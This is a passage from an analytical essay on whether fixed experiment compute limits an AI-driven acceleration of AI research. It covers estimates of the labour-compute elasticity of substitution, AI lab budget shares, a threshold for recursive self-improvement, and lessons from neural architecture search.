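An earlier METR analysis of the same contest helps explain why agents find the easy gains first. A METR researcher used a coding agent to classify the 77 records up to March 2026 by where each idea came from. Together, those records made training 31 times as fast.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times | 55% |
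| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times | 32% |
| Invented for the contest | 1.6 times | 14% |

The shares compare logarithms, as before, and add up to 101 because of rounding. Most of the progress came from applying what others had already worked out. Ideas that the analysis rated shallow or moderate, such as switching to a new library, accounted for a factor of about 21. The factor of 1.6 understates what invention contributed, since other researchers had to invent the imported ideas first.

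Original ideas also take more work. METR estimates that an invented change took about eight times as many hours per 1 percent of speed-up as an imported one. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, but a third of the later ones were, as the supply of unused published ideas ran down. Four records are credited jointly to an AI system and a person, and all four used imported or adapted ideas of shallow or moderate depth. That is too few to show that agents can't invent, especially since many recent human records look similar. One of the four did correct a mistake that people had missed for months, in which the compiled code ignored a setting.

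Language models are trained on research papers and software libraries, so they can supply existing ideas with very little inference. A team whose code lacks several years of published improvements can therefore expect to gain far more from an agent than a leading laboratory can if it has already used those improvements.

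## What forecasts of automated research assume about the exchange

Research agents add labour to AI research, but experiments still require computation. Anyone forecasting how fast AI could improve itself must therefore assume how far extra labour can make up for a fixed number of chips. The early forecasters who cited architecture search were addressing other questions.

### Early uses of the result

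In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated how much computation well-known AI results had used, and found that the largest amounts had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. OpenAI named architecture search as one of the techniques behind the latest growth. Spreading one training run over more chips had started to bring diminishing returns, but a search can run thousands of separate trials at the same time. OpenAI's explanation did not include the designers' time that a search might save.

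OpenAI counted all 12,800 networks in Zoph and Le's search as one result. Counting arithmetic operations gave an estimate of 22 petaflop/s-days, and multiplying 800 GPUs by 28 days and a likely speed per GPU gave 31. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second. The rough agreement between the estimates is further evidence that the search used around 20,000 GPU-days, since 22,400 GPU-hours would be only 1.3 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI estimated that training the original Transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 250 times less than the lower figure for the search. OpenAI's trend therefore mixed large single training runs with large numbers of small experiments.

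In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) focused on the labour side of the exchange. He argued that advances in AI will gradually speed up all human tasks, that the parts of AI research not yet automated are human tasks, and that AI will therefore speed up all of AI research. Google's search for cells and architectures was one of his four examples of automation already under way. The example illustrates the argument more than it supports it, because the conclusion follows from a premise that Drexler introduces as a hypothesis. He expected people to go on defining search spaces and supplying the fundamental ideas for some time, but he thought even narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of those ideas. He left the computation needed for this testing out of his three-step argument.

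### A formula for research progress

Later forecasters borrowed a formula from economics that includes both inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of AI algorithms, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, supplied by people or AI systems. The constant θ sets the scale, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The function F combines the two inputs into research effort:

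F(K, L) = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computation and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how readily one input replaces the other. If wages double relative to the price of computation, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use 2^σ times as much computation per researcher. That is four times as much if σ is 2 and about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

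Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of labour and computation, weighted equally, and then gets ten times the labour but no more computation. Its research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5√10)², or about 4.3, if the elasticity of substitution is 2, and to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8, if the elasticity is 0.5.

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
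|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If σ is below 1, labour and computation are complements, and the fixed computation puts a ceiling on research effort. That ceiling would stop an acceleration driven by software alone, in which AI systems do the research and better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates this loop, holding experiment compute constant while labour grows in proportion to software quality. With σ below 1, research effort levels off near the ceiling as the workforce grows, while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

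The exception is a φ above 1, but then a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. An elasticity above 1 removes the ceiling, but progress accelerates only if φ + λ also exceeds 1, so that the gains from extra labour outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. If companies minimise costs, the formula implies that

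ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r the price of computation. The slope of this line is the elasticity, and it came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Computation had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had used much more of it per employee, as they would if the two were good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then redefined one input. Testing ideas for larger models may require larger experiments, so the second version counts near-frontier experiments, calculated as research computation divided by the computation used to train the company's models. The elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in this model, so they treat it as zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

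The answers differ because a single operation became cheaper, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages, as the models grew. The companies were switching to a cheaper input if we count operations, but if we count experiments, they were spending a growing share of their money on an input whose price was rising. A company does that only if it can't easily manage without the input.

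Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The version based on raw computation has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the slope completely, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct.

The weakest figures are those for research computation, which the researchers couldn't observe. A press report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The fixed ratio makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so they warn that the estimate near zero "could be badly wrong." The dataset also has only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

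The paper reports similar results in all its checks, but the higher estimate varies more than this implies. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of computation. A value below 1 would restore the ceiling.

### Whether experiments have to be large

These two estimates reflect an argument over the size of experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, disputes sceptics' use of elasticities from manufacturing. A typical value, 0.7, would cap AI progress at five or six times its current speed, however many AI researchers were added. But factories rarely change their ratio of labour to capital by more than a factor of about two, whereas the forecast involves changes of many orders of magnitude. The factory figures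 also don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster.

The note's most important objection is that researchers need experiments, and need chips only to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so software progress increases both inputs at once. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of those because companies use the same algorithms to build a better frontier model.

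Forethought replies that laboratories may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. It adds that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though training runs grew faster than the supply of chips and so reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run.

The historical reply is evidence against an elasticity of zero, but it could be consistent with a value such as 0.7, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years. The strength of the reply about extrapolation depends on which ideas are being tested, since small experiments would have understated the Transformer's advantage. Forethought favors an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of computation hardly matters at first, as the table shows, but it does matter after several more orders of magnitude. The note's author estimates a 10 to 40 percent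 chance that effective training computation will increase 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

### What the budgets show

At today's prices, three AI companies appear to spend more on research computation than on staff. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computation for research and development in 2025, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Because the last figure includes more than staff, research computation made up at least 59 percent of combined spending on research computation and staff, by this estimate. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their staff costs separately when they went public. For the parts of 2025 that their filings cover, the same share was 75 percent at MiniMax and 72 percent at Z.ai.

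If a company minimises its costs, using 1 percent more of an input raises output by 1 percent multiplied by that input's share of spending. On Anthropic's figures, 1 percent more labour would add at most 0.41 percent to research effort. Even with an elasticity of substitution of 1, which puts no ceiling on the gain from adding labour, ten times the labour would multiply research effort by only 2.6. The true figure is lower, because the $2.9 billion includes pay for people who sell the product or run the offices.

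The elasticity can't be inferred from a single year's budget shares. A laboratory may spend heavily on computation because it has substituted computation for labour, or because it can't test ideas for large models any other way, and the shares could be the same in both cases.

Most research computation goes into exploration. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computation in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the arithmetic performed is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

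If these estimates are right, OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on other research computation as on final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training. An error in the assumed ratio would affect their slopes only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

OpenAI's total research computation was therefore about ten times what its final runs used, near the bottom of Dean's range of 5 to 1,000 times for techniques like AutoML. A company with that budget can't run thousands of full-size trials for each model. It has to rely on small experiments and someone's judgement about which large ones are worth running.

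Denain and Wu also looked for signs that knowledge reduces the need for experiments. A company behind the frontier can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours or the leaders' models and skip much of the exploration, so it should devote a larger share of its research computation to final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai hardly does, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent if its Hailuo models, whose training cost is very uncertain, are excluded. With only three companies, Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion.

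### The fifteen percent threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to avoid estimating the whole formula. They ask how much each improvement in AI capability helps produce the next one. Progress accelerates without any growth in people or computation if the product of three responses exceeds 1:

1. how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort
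2. how much research effort rises with AI capability
3. how much AI capability rises with algorithmic efficiency

They assume that algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to research inputs, a response of 1, because both have roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms 2.72 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points, so each point must raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

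To estimate the actual figure, they compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold.

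The comparison is rough, as Cunningham and colleagues say. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and it measures people's productivity, whereas research also needs computation. If labour's share is the 41 percent implied by Anthropic's budget, four times the labour yields 1.8 times the research effort, or less than 4 percent per point.

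The gain per point may still be above the threshold. The 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to be rising. If it had climbed steadily from zero, it would now be about 18 percent. The threshold may also be lower. The highest estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in inputs, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent average.

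Anthropic's staff have since informally estimated a twelvefold gain, which would almost exactly match the threshold over 16 points. But that estimate is for internal models, which probably score higher than Opus 4.8, and it has the same weaknesses as the fourfold figure.

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that companies could publish to narrow this down: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the laboratories, how research spending divides between staff, data, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference. OpenAI's usage figures show rapid growth, but not what part of total research spending the agents account for.

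One proposal for measuring the elasticity is for a company to give its teams random amounts of labour and computation. Ho and Whitfill make a similar case in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, arguing that the existing data are shakier than most people realise. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. Their guesses would need to be precise, because with equal weights on labour and computation, doubling the researchers alone raises research effort by 33 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46 percent if it is 2. The difference becomes large only with much bigger changes than any manager has seen.

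### Better AI researchers or more of them

Another weakness of formulas that treat labour as a single quantity is that they imply some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) gives this example in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

Tadepalli divides research into many tasks instead. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of inference compute can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, so the AI workforce doesn't grow. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, which in his model means a return above 1 for each.

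Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by dividing its growth rate, 0.92 a year in logarithms, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, which gives 1.07. He estimates the return on capability from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and gets 3.45. In simulations that vary all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. His firmer result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of cases, which makes it the more likely obstacle to an explosion. Efficiency is also poorly measured, with published growth rates that differ by a factor of ten.

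His model leaves out experiment compute, although he calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The 49 percent figure therefore assumes that AI researchers never have to wait for experiments.

### Labour for computation, and computation for labour

Architecture search used more experiment compute to save labour. These forecasts depend on the opposite exchange, in which abundant AI labour saves experiment compute.

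The formula works the same way in both directions. With an elasticity of 2 and equal weights, four times the computation could replace every researcher, and four times the researchers could replace every computer. Dean's second equation, data plus a hundred times the computation, makes sense in this framework only if the elasticity is above 1, because at 1 or below, research effort falls to zero when the expertise does. It isn't believable that research as a whole could run entirely without researchers or entirely without computers, so even if an elasticity of 2.58 describes what the four companies did, it can't hold for every mixture of people and machines.

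Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated a similar formula for image recognition and object detection between 2012 and 2021, the field and period in which architecture search flourished. They compared each project's use of computation with its team's human capital, which they measured with a program trained to predict citations and journal rankings. They estimated an elasticity close to 1, though their method relies on an approximation that is most accurate near that value.

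Their combined estimates imply that Dean's hundredfold increase in computation would make up for an 11- to 15-fold reduction in human capital. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and human capital has no natural unit, so the result doesn't mean that one researcher could do the work of eleven. But it suggests that computation could replace much of the field's expertise, though not all of it. The estimates of Besiroglu and colleagues also imply that an efficient laboratory of the time would have spent 29 to 44 percent of its budget on computation, well below the share the three companies spend now.

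In one striking case of the exchange that forecasters care about, ENAS cut the computation needed for an architecture search by a factor of about a thousand. A saving that large would remove almost any bottleneck. But the old method had been unusually wasteful, and a team can eliminate such waste only once. The winning network also still needed a full training run. Nobody knows how many savings of that size remain in the way laboratories test large language models, or whether a million AI researchers would find them much sooner than a thousand people.

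The 2017 results suggest that a program may take over proposing designs once trials are small and a computer can score them. Architectures for today's largest models don't meet these conditions well. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with architectures than with making finished models run faster, because testing an architecture takes a lot of compute. ENAS also shows that forecasters shouldn't treat an exchange rate as constant.

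The results aren't enough to estimate an elasticity for AI research as a whole. Google's search automated only one task, and nobody recorded how much labour it saved. Zoph and Le also worked on a fixed problem with a great deal of computation, and they never tested what a much larger group of researchers could have achieved with the same 800 GPUs.
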